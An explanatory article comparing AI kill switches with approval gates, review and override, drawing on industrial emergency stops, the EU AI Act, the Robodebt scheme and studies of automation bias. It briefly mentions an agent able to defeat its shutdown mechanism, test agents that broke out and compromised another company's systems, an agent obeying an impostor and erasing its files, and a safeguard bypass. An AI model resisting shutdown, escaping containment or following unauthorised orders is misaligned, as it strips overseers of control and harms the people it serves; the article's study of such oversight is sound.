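# AI kill switches and how they differ from human review and override

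## What a kill switch is

A kill switch stops a running system, or a whole function of it, regardless of whether any particular action it is taking is sound. The term comes from machinery and is now also used for artificial intelligence (AI). Two more familiar forms of human control, review and override, apply to individual decisions. In human review, a person examines decisions as a routine part of operation. In an override, a person replaces or disregards one decision while the system keeps running.

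### Stopping machines

Most factory machines have an emergency stop. The International Organization for Standardization's standard *Safety of machinery* (2015) sets out the common design rules. A single human action must trigger the stop. It must work at all times and take precedence over the machine's other operations, without impairing other protections such as fire suppression or the release of a trapped person. Once triggered, it must hold until someone deliberately resets it, and the reset alone must not restart the machine.

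Under the same standard, anyone deciding whether to press the button should not have to consider what pressing it will do. Engineers work out in advance how hard to brake, in what order to cut the power, and which equipment has to stay on, such as a magnetic clamp holding a workpiece. ISO exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. It also treats the stop as an addition to guards and other safeguards, never a replacement for them.

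*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous systems, takes the button at the foot of an escalator as its base case. It is about as simple as a stop can get. The hazard is easy to see, and anyone may press the button. Even so, in February 2026 a man's shirt caught in an escalator at a station near Boston. He lay there for more than twenty minutes while riders went past and nobody pressed the marked button, and he died ten days later.

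A dead-man's control stops a machine when the operator lets go of a handle, lever or pedal, so nobody has to choose to stop it. Every walk-behind lawn mower sold in the United States since 1982 has one, and its blades must stop within three seconds of release. The European Union's machinery rules call for hold-to-run controls on much powered lifting machinery, and for a device that stops self-propelled underground rail machinery if the driver loses control. The basic design's weakness is that it detects pressure, not attention. In 2003 a train driver south of Sydney died of a heart attack at the controls, and his slumped body kept the pedal down. Many trains now also sound a buzzer every minute or so and brake if the driver does not respond. The electronic equivalent of a dead-man's control is a keep-alive signal, a message that must keep arriving or the system stops.

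Nuclear engineers call the sudden shutdown of a reactor a scram. It usually works by rapidly inserting control rods, which absorb the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. The word goes back to the first reactor, Chicago Pile 1, which reached a sustained chain reaction on 2 December 1942. According to a popular story, it stands for "safety control rod axe man", after the physicist Norman Hilberry, who stood by that day with an axe, ready to cut a rope and drop a backup rod into the pile. Thomas Wellock, historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), doubts that story in the NRC's *Putting the Axe to the 'Scram' Myth*. Warren Nyer, who was also there, told Wellock that a colleague named Volney Wilson was assembling an electrical panel with a big red button when somebody asked what you do after pushing it. Wilson said that you scram out of there. Hilberry did have an axe, though,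 and Nyer and a few others had a cadmium solution to dump on the pile if everything else failed.

Refineries and chemical plants often use automatic shutdown systems that don't need a person to trigger them. Such a system, called a safety instrumented system, consists of sensors, control logic and shutdown valves. When a measured condition such as pressure crosses a threshold, the system brings the plant to a safe state, in which the stopped plant causes no further harm. Perez notes that in a common arrangement, a loss of power or signal also shuts the plant down, so the plant doesn't keep running when the safety system has lost either one. Engineers fix the order of the shutdown steps in advance, because cutting the power to a vessel full of hot, pressurised material can cause the release they want to prevent.

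These devices have little in common physically, but the power to halt sits in the same place in each. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) describes that power as a property of the environment in which a process runs, not of the process itself. The control rods drop regardless of what the chain reaction is doing. Nobody has to judge the output item by item, either. Someone who stops a bottling line does not inspect the bottles first, so the sound bottles stop along with the cracked ones.

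Engineers have to build that separation, and it can be lost. In 2017 investigators found the Triton malware, designed to reprogram safety controllers, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. Perez points out that attackers can target a shutdown layer if it runs on software.

### The same idea in AI

Model weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how an AI model turns an input into an output. Inference is running the trained model on a new input. Halting inference stops the model, but the weights stay on the disk, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable computers can start it again.

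A model by itself only produces output. In Perez's example, a model asked to send an email emits a request, and the email goes out only if the program that runs the model and holds the email account carries out that request. An AI agent combines a model with such a program to carry out tasks over many steps, using tools, accounts or devices. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a consensus report on AI safety research from a meeting in Singapore, write that this ability to act, with direct effects on other systems, separates agents from earlier generative AI. A deployed decision system is any software in real use whose outputs settle or strongly shape decisions about people, money or machines. This broader category includes systems that contain no agent or even a language model.

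Two invented cases illustrate the terms. In the first, a welfare office uses software, here called the benefits system, to decide benefit claims. The system checks several thousand claims a week against income records, then pays each one, refuses it or refers it for investigation. In the second, a mid-sized company has given an AI agent, here called the accounts agent, access to its accounting software, bank account and shared files. The agent pays invoices, matches payments to the ledger and tidies folders, mostly while nobody is watching.

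When a welfare office uses an AI system to decide claims, human review means that a caseworker reads the file behind a refusal and judges whether the refusal is right. If the caseworker changes it to a payment, that is an override, and the system moves on to the next claim. A kill switch would halt all automated refusals at once, or the whole system. It would stop correct refusals along with mistaken ones, so nobody would have to identify the mistakes first.

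The company might require a manager's permission for any payment above $5,000. This is an approval gate, a form of review in which an action does not happen until a person permits it. The gate would not stop the agent from deleting the rest of a folder it had already started on. The company would also need a way to end the program that runs the agent, or to revoke the agent's passwords, while it is working.

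Interruptibility makes such a stop dependable. It means that authorised people can pause or stop the system at any point, and the system does not prevent them. The accounts agent could have an approval gate on every payment and still lack interruptibility, for example because no one on the staff knows how to stop a job once it has begun. Bengio and colleagues also list interruptibility and human oversight as separate entries among their ten principles for managing the risks of agents.

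### Device, disposition and legal power

People use "kill switch" to mean a device, a disposition of the AI system, or a legal power, often without saying which.

In the sense inherited from machinery, a kill switch is a device. *AI Kill Switches*, a guide for policymakers by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines kill switches as systems that let organisations rapidly shut down processes believed to be contributing to an ongoing harmful or unwanted event. The definition is deliberately broad. It covers cutting the power to one chip as well as to an entire data centre, which is far more disruptive.

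The disposition is the AI system's own tendency to accept correction, including shutdown, from those responsible for it. Researchers call this corrigibility. Machinery has no equivalent because, as Perez puts it, a train resists stopping only through its momentum, whereas a sufficiently capable agent can model its shutdown mechanism and act to defeat it.

Lee and colleagues use the term "external AI kill switch" for text placed in a web page, or in other material that a malicious agent reads, to make the agent halt. They present it as the AI counterpart of the emergency stop button and the scram. The label can mislead, because the text works only if the agent responds by halting, and they accept that such a switch must elicit corrigibility. The halt therefore depends on the agent itself, more like a shouted order to stop than a power cutoff.

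An agent can also be too willing to shut down. Perez describes a documented case in which a stranger adopted the display name of an agent's owner and began giving orders. The agent erased its files, handed over its administrator rights and switched itself off without checking whether the stranger was entitled to give those orders.

That entitlement is the legal power to order a stop, with rules about when and on what evidence it may be used. Perez argues that lawmakers have neglected it because the image of a switch makes stopping look like an engineering job. In Perez's account, a complete arrangement has to settle what can be interrupted, who may interrupt it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts in the decision. Railways have long separated the device from the power. On current British carriages, pulling the passenger alarm between stations sends a message but does not apply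 the brakes. The driver decides whether to stop at once or continue to a platform.

Several events in the summer and autumn of 2026 brought the phrase "kill switch" into general use. In June, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. In July, OpenAI disclosed that agents under test had broken out and compromised the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. In September, according to Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* in *Scientific American*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI progress, the heads of rival firms backed the call, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark suggested mandatory kill switches.

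The June episode shows the difference between the device and the power to use it. Nobody doubted that Anthropic could cut off access, and it did, but the dispute was about the power. The government pointed to a demonstrated way to bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that a decision to block a model should be made through a fair and transparent statutory process.

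### The dispute over the metaphor

Hall asked several specialists what an AI kill switch would be, and they could not agree on whether "switch" was the right word. Mark Nitzberg, executive director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, started with the example of one big switch that shuts off all the machines in a factory, and called the AI version more of an aspiration than a reality. He did suggest a design that works like a dead-man's control for data centres, in which every chip would stop operating unless it received a message from the authorities each minute. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, considered a local switch technically trivial ("You literally unplug a cable") but thought acting on a global scale would be almost impossible.

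Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, preferred the phrase "an ecosystem of actions" that can stop, isolate or safely degrade a system. In Kahana's view, these work only if a company has decided in advance how it will respond when something goes wrong. Dylan Baker, a research engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, objected to the metaphor, arguing that AI is a web of interconnected technologies and that boiling it down to a single kill switch is "reductive". Perez mostly sides with the critics and complains that the vocabulary makes stopping a system look mechanical and binary.

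As critics say, the image of a single kill switch is inaccurate for AI, and it was never accurate for factories either. A chemical plant has alarms, relief valves and physical containment as well as an automatic shutdown. Chicago Pile 1 had an axe and a cadmium solution in reserve. Engineers still fitted the switches, as one layer among several, so the critics' objection is more an argument against relying on a single switch than against having any.

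How misleading the word "switch" is also depends on the system being stopped. If the benefits system runs on servers that the welfare office controls, "switch" is close to a literal description, at least of the halt itself. The word fits the accounts agent less well, because the agent holds logins at a bank and a software supplier, may have scheduled payments for Friday, and probably relies on a model running in another company's data centre. Ending one program could leave those payments in place.

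## How stopping a system differs from reviewing and overriding its decisions

A caseworker who corrects one wrong refusal and a manager who shuts down the whole benefits system both exercise human control, and people often group the two together. In *The Accelerated Swivel Chair*, an opinion piece about workers who check AI output, Bhasker (2026) mentions "override or kill-switch controls" alongside the routine review of doubtful outputs. This grouping is harmless unless an organisation assumes that having one kind of control means it has the other.

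### Five controls compared

An approval gate comes before an action, while after-the-fact review comes once a decision has taken effect, either because staff check a sample or because the person affected appeals. Aalto University's course page *Human Oversight and Appropriate Automation* distinguishes the two by purpose, with review checking quality and approval preserving authority. A manager who approves a payment takes responsibility for it, no matter how quickly they read the invoice.

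In live supervision, a person watches the system while it runs and steps in if something looks wrong. Engineers call this having a human "on the loop". With a human "in the loop", the system cannot proceed without the person.

| | Approval gate | After-the-fact review | Override | Live supervision | Kill switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it acts on | One proposed action | One past decision, or a sample of them | One output | The running system's behaviour | The whole system, or a whole function |
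| When | Before the action | Hours to years later | Before or after the output takes effect | Throughout operation | During operation, once there is a reason to stop |
| If nobody acts | The action waits | The decision stands | The output stands | The system runs on | The system runs on, unless it needs a keep-alive signal |
| What the person must know | Whether this action is right | Whether this decision was right | What the right answer is | What normal operation looks like | Whether running on is worse than stopping |
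| How often people use it | For every action it covers | Routinely, or on appeal | Whenever someone disagrees with an output | Continuously | Rarely, perhaps never |
| What a mistake costs | One bad action goes ahead, or one good action waits | One error stays, or one sound decision changes | One wrong answer replaces a right one | A fault spreads while the supervisor misses it | A false stop withholds all the good decisions; a missed stop lets all the bad ones continue |

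Stopping a system requires very different knowledge from overriding one of its decisions. A caseworker with a claimant's file can see that one refusal is wrong, but can't tell from that file whether the error is a one-off. A technician who sees that refusals have tripled since Tuesday has good reason to stop the system, but can't say which refusals are wrong.

Organisations probably assign the power to stop a system so differently from the power to override its decisions because a mistaken stop can do more harm. A junior caseworker who wrongly overrides a refusal makes one bad payment, but if the same caseworker wrongly stops the system, several thousand people wait for their money.

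Live supervision, unlike the other controls, does not by itself change what a system does. A supervisor who notices a problem still has to override an output or stop the system, so a company that employs someone to watch an AI accounts agent gains little if that person cannot interrupt it.

Perez considers a stop narrower than oversight in one respect, because it is a last resort for when the usual protections have failed. But a machine can also stop on its own, without human involvement, and call somebody afterwards. Certified flight-control systems can even take control of an aircraft away from its crew.

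### What happens when nobody acts

Suppose a company's accounts agent is still working on Friday evening after everyone has gone home. It proposes to pay an $8,000 invoice, and the approval gate holds the payment until Monday because no manager is there to approve it. The agent also begins deleting a folder of contracts that it has mistaken for duplicates. The company has a kill switch, but nobody is there to use it, so the deletions continue all weekend.

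Both controls worked as designed. The gate stays shut until someone opens it, whereas the kill switch leaves the agent running until someone uses it. If the person responsible is absent, distracted or undecided, the gate therefore holds up legitimate work, while the kill switch lets a faulty agent continue. A company that relies on a kill switch needs someone awake, informed and willing to act when the fault occurs, while one that relies on a gate needs someone available whenever there is legitimate work to approve.

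Holding payments until a manager approves them has its own drawbacks. Suppliers wait for their money, and managers with a long queue are tempted to approve payments without reading them. The company might also set the gate to approve any payment automatically after 48 hours. Payments would then go through unless a manager objected in time.

The default can depend on a small detail of the software, even when the model and its output are the same. In Aalto's example, a support assistant drafts replies to customers and creates tickets for the staff. If the program creates a ticket as soon as the model mentions one, the system has made an operational decision on its own. If the program displays the draft and waits, it creates the ticket only after the operator confirms it.

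A kill switch leaves a system running until someone stops it, whereas a keep-alive signal, as in Nitzberg's proposal for chips in data centres, lets it run only while the signal continues. If the accounts agent had needed a member of staff to renew its permission every hour, the deletions would have ended on Friday evening, but the legitimate jobs scheduled for the weekend would also have been stopped. The signal also has to come from someone who is paying attention. The slumped train driver's weight showed only that something was on the pedal, and if the company automates the renewal to avoid the nuisance, the signal will show only that the timer works.

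In practice, AI systems involved in harmful incidents usually keep running. Perez had two language models classify incidents from a public database of AI harms and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis. This figure probably makes stops look rarer than they are, since a system stopped in time may never cause a harm worth recording.

### Ten thousand decisions a day

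Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets 2% of them wrong, which is 200 errors. Reviewers check a random 5%, or 500 decisions, of which about 10 are wrong. They correct 80% of those errors, or about 8 a day, and the other 192 or so wrong decisions go out.

Then an engineer installs a bad update and the error rate rises to 30%, or 3,000 errors a day. The reviewers now see 150 of those errors and correct 120, fifteen times as many as before. Their work appears to have improved if they judge it by the number of corrections, but 2,880 wrong decisions still go out each day.

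If *N* is the number of decisions, *e* the error rate, *s* the share that reviewers check and *c* the share of errors they correct among those they see, then:

wrong decisions going out = *N* × *e* × (1 − *s* × *c*)

Here *s* × *c* is 0.05 × 0.8, or 0.04, so the reviewers remove 4% of the errors whether the system is working well or badly. The number that remain rises in proportion to the error rate. Hiring twenty times as many reviewers would let the office check every decision, but with the same accuracy, 40 errors would still go out on an ordinary day and 600 on a day with the bad update.

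Now suppose someone stops the system six hours after the update. By then it has made 2,500 decisions, 750 of them wrong. The reviewers have corrected 30 of those, and the other 720 have gone out. Stopping the system prevents another 2,160 wrong decisions from going out that day, but it also withholds 5,250 correct ones.

| The day | Wrong decisions going out | Correct decisions withheld |
|---|---:|---:|
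| Ordinary day, reviewers check 5% | 192 | 0 |
| Ordinary day, reviewers check everything | 40 | 0 |
| Ordinary day, system stopped throughout | 0 | 9,800 |
| Bad update, reviewers check 5% | 2,880 | 0 |
| Bad update, reviewers check everything | 600 | 0 |
| Bad update, reviewers check 5%, stop after six hours | 720 | 5,250 |

Checking every decision would let through slightly fewer errors than stopping the system after six hours, and it would withhold nothing. But the office would have to pay for all those reviewers every day of the year in case of a bad update. Each hour of delay in stopping the system lets through another 120 wrong decisions, so a stop within five hours would let through fewer errors than checking every decision.

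Whether the stop is worthwhile depends on what the decisions are. It withholds about 2.4 correct decisions for each wrong one it prevents. That is worthwhile if a wrong decision takes away someone's rent money and a withheld one arrives a day late, but much less so if the withheld decisions are themselves urgent payments. On an ordinary day the ratio would be about 51 to 1, and hardly anyone would stop a system at that ratio.

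The kill switch therefore does not prevent the 192 errors that go out on each ordinary day, which add up to about 70,000 a year. The bad update would have to run unnoticed for more than three weeks to cause as many errors. An organisation with an excellent kill switch but poor review could easily do most of its damage on days when nothing seemed wrong.

Review can provide evidence that a system should be stopped, though. In this example, reviewers normally correct one error every three hours, but after the update they correct five an hour. Anyone counting the corrections would notice the increase quickly, but a reviewer who only fixes each case might not.

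These figures assume that decisions arrive evenly over 24 hours and that reviewers stay equally accurate as errors mount. The 80% is also an assumption rather than a measurement of how human reviewers perform.

### Override and stop in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act treats override and stopping as separate capabilities. Its human oversight rules apply to high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes systems used to decide on public benefits or assess people's creditworthiness. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's text consolidated as of 27 July 2026, requires providers to supply these systems in a form that enables the people overseeing them to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

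The first three, in Article 14(4)(a) to (c), concern understanding. Overseers must be able to grasp the system's capacities and limits and monitor it for anomalies, to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, and to interpret that output correctly. The other two concern action:

- Under point (d), overseers must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
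- Under point (e), they must be able to intervene in the system's operation, or interrupt it through a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

A benefits system that lets caseworkers change any refusal on screen would satisfy the override part of point (d). It would not satisfy point (e) if the only way to halt the system were to telephone the supplier, who might not answer. A stop button alone would not let a caseworker change an individual refusal. Point (e) covers somewhat more than a kill switch, since intervening in a system's operation could also mean slowing or restricting it.

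Article 14(5) adds an approval gate for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider two checks disproportionate.

The stop provision requires a way to stop the system but leaves its use largely open. Perez points out that the provider must build this capability and the deployer must arrange oversight, but neither duty settles who may order a halt or on what evidence. Separately, Article 26(5) requires deployers to suspend use when they have reason to consider that the system presents certain risks.

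None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a regulation of 8 July 2026, amended the Act. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), it postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists by purpose, including benefits and credit, and the later one to AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

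### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, known publicly as Robodebt, to claim back supposed overpayments from people who had received welfare. The software applied fairly simple rules and most people would not now call it AI, but it was a decision system used on a very large scale. A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes reported on the scheme in July 2023.

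The commission's overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), describes how the scheme raised debts. The Department of Human Services compared the income people had declared with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the two differed, the department asked the person to explain the difference online. If the person did not reply or could not explain it, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights in that period and raised a debt for any fortnight in which the average was too high for the benefit paid.

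The law based entitlement on what a person had earned in each fortnight. Suppose a hypothetical student earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year, then had no work and claimed benefits in the second half. Averaging that income over 26 fortnights gives A$500 a fortnight throughout the year, so the student would appear to have been working while on benefits and to owe money.

Failing to respond counted against recipients, because the system then used averaging to calculate their debts. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact, so officials could have expected averaging in a majority of cases. According to the department's figures, 99,404 people in the online phase, or 76%, had debts based on averaging as of 27 January 2017. Staff had examined about 20,000 files a year by hand before the scheme, whereas after September 2016 the system was sending out 20,000 notices a week.

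Many people who appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal won. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the commission counted 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied with debts calculated by averaging, and 114 in which it accepted the method. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled in March 2017 that averaging was unlawful, and did so four more times that year.

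Carney's first ruling directed the department to recalculate one person's debt from real fortnightly pay records. The department did not appeal. It followed the tribunal's orders in individual cases and went on averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish its first-level rulings, so other recipients had little chance of hearing about them. An appeal by the department would have made the question public.

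Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, estimates that only about one in 2,000 of the scheme's 794,000 unfounded debts reached external review. Even if the tribunal had corrected all of those, it would have made almost no difference to the total. The commission likewise concluded that "individual recourse to review could make no impression" on a massive systemic failure, in a passage quoted in the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

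Correcting a single case could even help keep the scheme going. In 2019 a recipient named Masterton challenged a debt in the Federal Court. Government lawyers advised that averaging could not establish the debt. The department could have defended the method and obtained a ruling, but instead it recalculated the debt to zero in the hope of ending the case. This gave Masterton a complete remedy but delayed a ruling on the method for everyone else.

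The commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme in early 2017, when its unfairness and probable illegality became apparent. In August 2018, a law firm's draft advice found that averaging income was not permitted, but officials neither had the advice finalised nor acted on it. On 19 November 2019, 32 months after Carney's first ruling, the minister announced that the government would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income.

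Officials could have stopped averaging on any working day, so the delay was not due to the lack of a switch. But the department was under pressure to deliver savings, and the Attorney-General's Department's summary records the commission's finding that "it was never an option to stop". The commission also found dishonesty and collusion to conceal the scheme's lack of a legal basis. A rule requiring suspension after a certain number of adverse rulings might have helped, though officials determined to keep the scheme running could have resisted that too.

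The 2019 stop prevented new averaged debts, but the existing ones stood until somebody reversed them. In 2020 the government announced that it would refund or cancel them, which meant paying back A$746 million to about 381,000 people. This was in effect a mass override. The scheme was budgeted to save A$4.8 billion, but the commission put its net cost at about A$565 million.

### Pausing, rolling back and disabling one function

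Several common measures fall between correcting a decision and shutting a system down. It is useful to group these measures with kill switches if they don't require someone to judge decisions one at a time, even when most of the system stays on.

A pause passes that test because it halts sound and unsound decisions together, though with the intention of resuming. When people stop a system, they may not know whether they are pausing it or ending it. When Anthropic withdrew its two models in June 2026, nobody could say how long the withdrawal would last. Perez recounts how the company restored access in stages. After training a filter to block the demonstrated bypass, it returned the public model, Claude Fable 5, worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the withdrawal.

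Rolling back means replacing a faulty version with an earlier one. In the example of 10,000 decisions a day, suppose engineers restore the old version after six hours instead of shutting the system down. The remaining 7,500 decisions go out with the usual 2% error rate, and 144 more wrong decisions get through review, making 864 for the day. This is still a far better result than a full stop, because 7,350 people receive correct decisions that a full stop would have withheld.

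Rolling back an update requires more knowledge than stopping the system. The engineers have to be right that the update caused the trouble, and the old version has to work with the current data. If they are wrong, the fault continues while people believe it is fixed. When the cause is unclear, they can stop the system first and roll it back later. Rolling back the software would not have fixed Robodebt, because income averaging was part of the scheme's design from the start.

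A kill switch can also disable one function instead of the whole system. The welfare office could halt automated refusals but let automated payments continue, so that nobody lost money to a wrong refusal while staff investigated, though wrong payments would still go out. The Robodebt announcement of November 2019 was a stop of this kind, since it ended the use of income averaging as the sole basis for a debt but left other debt recovery in place.

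The government had already tried two narrower measures. From February to August 2017, the department suspended averaging for people who had received a first letter but had not started or finished the review. The minister also required a manual step before the system calculated a debt by averaging. Neither measure ended averaging. Because the formula was unlawful, a debt calculated with it was still unlawful even if staff carried out the manual step correctly.

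Carney describes later Australian cases that went better. After a tribunal ruled in 2024 on how officials had matched earnings to payment periods, the government fairly promptly suspended recovery of the affected overpayments. It also paused automated cancellations of some unemployment payments, "if very belatedly", once officials realised the cancellations did not match the law. Some of the paused measures were due to restart on 26 October 2026.

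The British government, by contrast, refused to change Universal Credit, its main working-age benefit, after similar findings about irregular earnings. It said rebuilding the scheme would cost too much. Officials can switch off one function cheaply only if the designers made it separable from the rest, and designers usually make that choice years before anyone wants to switch the function off.

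## How well human review and override work in practice

The example of 10,000 decisions a day assumed that reviewers correct 80% of the errors they see. In experiments, people checking AI output often correct a much smaller share, which varies widely with the task and the reviewer.

### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong and other evidence contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it in medicine and policing.

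In the summer of 2025, researchers gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, and each could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors given the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average for diagnostic reasoning, while those given the recommendations with errors scored 73.3%.

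No group worked without AI, so the trial cannot show whether bad advice misled doctors or they merely lacked good advice. The pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) can distinguish the two, because the experts made their own estimates before following or rejecting the AI's. They judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample. In 560 assessments with AI, they changed their answer to agree with it 67 times. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38, about 7% of all assessments, replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Time pressure did not make harmful changes more common, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

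An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found a far stronger effect. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

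The results look so different partly because the researchers counted different things. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right and gave no bad advice to accept. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial that found harm from adopting a wrong AI answer in only 12 observations, or 0.2%, but that is also a share of the total. A hospital choosing software can reasonably be reassured by the 0.2%. Anyone relying on reviewers to catch a faulty system needs to know how they perform when the AI is wrong, and they performed badly on the mammograms.

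Reviewers also seem poor at noticing discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair AI or a discriminatory one. They followed the discriminatory AI's advice as often as the fair one's. This may be because discrimination can be visible only across many applications, and each reviewer sees them one at a time.

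### Losing vigilance

A reviewer who could easily spot an error may still miss it after approving dozens of harmless requests. Anthropic tested this with Claude Code, its agent for writing and running software on a user's computer. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment, in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked through coding sessions without knowing which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one ordinary permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

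At that rate, requiring approval for every command would let through 86% of the dangerous ones. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands and did not get worse as sessions grew longer.

Anthropic published these figures to support making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk, and someone protecting an employer's live database might check more carefully. But data from real sessions showed a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, though, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

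Better AI could make the problem worse. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua's earlier experiment with recruiters, found that those who had a low-quality AI learned to work with it better and improved their performance. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, similarly argues that the more reliable an agent is, the easier it is for people to become complacent and miss its occasional failures.

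*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists several possible remedies, including shorter shifts, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI. It also suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the user catches them. An organisation that did this could at least measure what share of errors its own reviewers catch, instead of assuming 80%.

### Overruling correct advice

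Overrides help only if people overrule the right decisions. Researchers have studied this most thoroughly among American bail judges, who decide whether defendants go free before trial.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines pretrial decisions in a large city where an algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, then recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

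It is hard to tell whether those overrides were right, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Cases reached judges more or less at random, and some judges released many more people than others, so the researchers used this variation to estimate the missing outcomes. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that lenient judges would not look worse just for being lenient.

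On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, a 15% increase. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the overrides of nearly 70% were no better than random. The weaker judges gave too much weight to factors that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk people after hearing an unrelated case about a defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. The other 10% beat the algorithm, apparently by using information it lacked well. In a survey, these judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

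People outside the courts also reject a lot of correct AI advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, on subjects ranging from skin cancer to fake videos. When a person's first judgment was wrong and the AI was right, the person adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time.

This seems hard to reconcile with automation bias, and evidence from courts makes it harder. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk scores in criminal justice and found no sign that judges relied on them too heavily. In the first randomised field trial of such a tool, with a sample of 1,891, judges followed its recommendations 70% of the time. Their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who worked without it.

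Berger and colleagues suggest that both patterns arise because people cannot tell correct advice from incorrect advice well enough. A judge with settled views then tends to overrule the system too often, while a programmer facing the fiftieth permission request tends to approve too often. In either case, an override is only weak evidence that the system was wrong.

### Green's critique of oversight laws

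Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that laws requiring human oversight can do harm if the oversight does not work. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, but an agency can comply by having an official click "approve". Others leave the final decision to a person's discretion. The most demanding call for "meaningful" oversight, in which the person can override the system, understands how it works and considers other relevant information.

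Green finds little evidence that human review and override reliably catch errors. When officials can override an algorithm, their changes often make decisions worse. Explanations of an algorithm's output can increase people's trust in wrong answers, and automation bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to verify the output.

Requiring human review may make a flawed system politically and legally acceptable. Green's main example is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges consult COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending, when sentencing. The court relied on judges' discretion and required a written list of concerns about the tool. It also upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use scores if they may only support sentences judges would have chosen anyway,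 and that scores meant to improve sentences have to influence them, which means the scores' errors will influence them too.

Green also argues that oversight rules shift blame from the officials who chose an algorithm to the junior staff who use it. Passi and Singh apply the existing term "moral crumple zone" to people in this position, who are better placed to take the blame for harm than to prevent it. Robodebt's manual step, which left the unlawful formula in place, fits Green's description.

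Under Green's alternative, an agency would have to explain in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, with evidence that any human oversight works, and get public approval before using it. If officials trust an algorithm only with many overrides, Green thinks they should improve it or stop using it.

The strongest reply is that people have overseen algorithms badly under particular arrangements, which doesn't show that they can't do it well. Green concedes that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. The best tenth of the bail judges also did better than the algorithm alone. A designer could start from cases like these and work out what a particular reviewer needs to catch a particular kind of error. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) takes roughly this approach.

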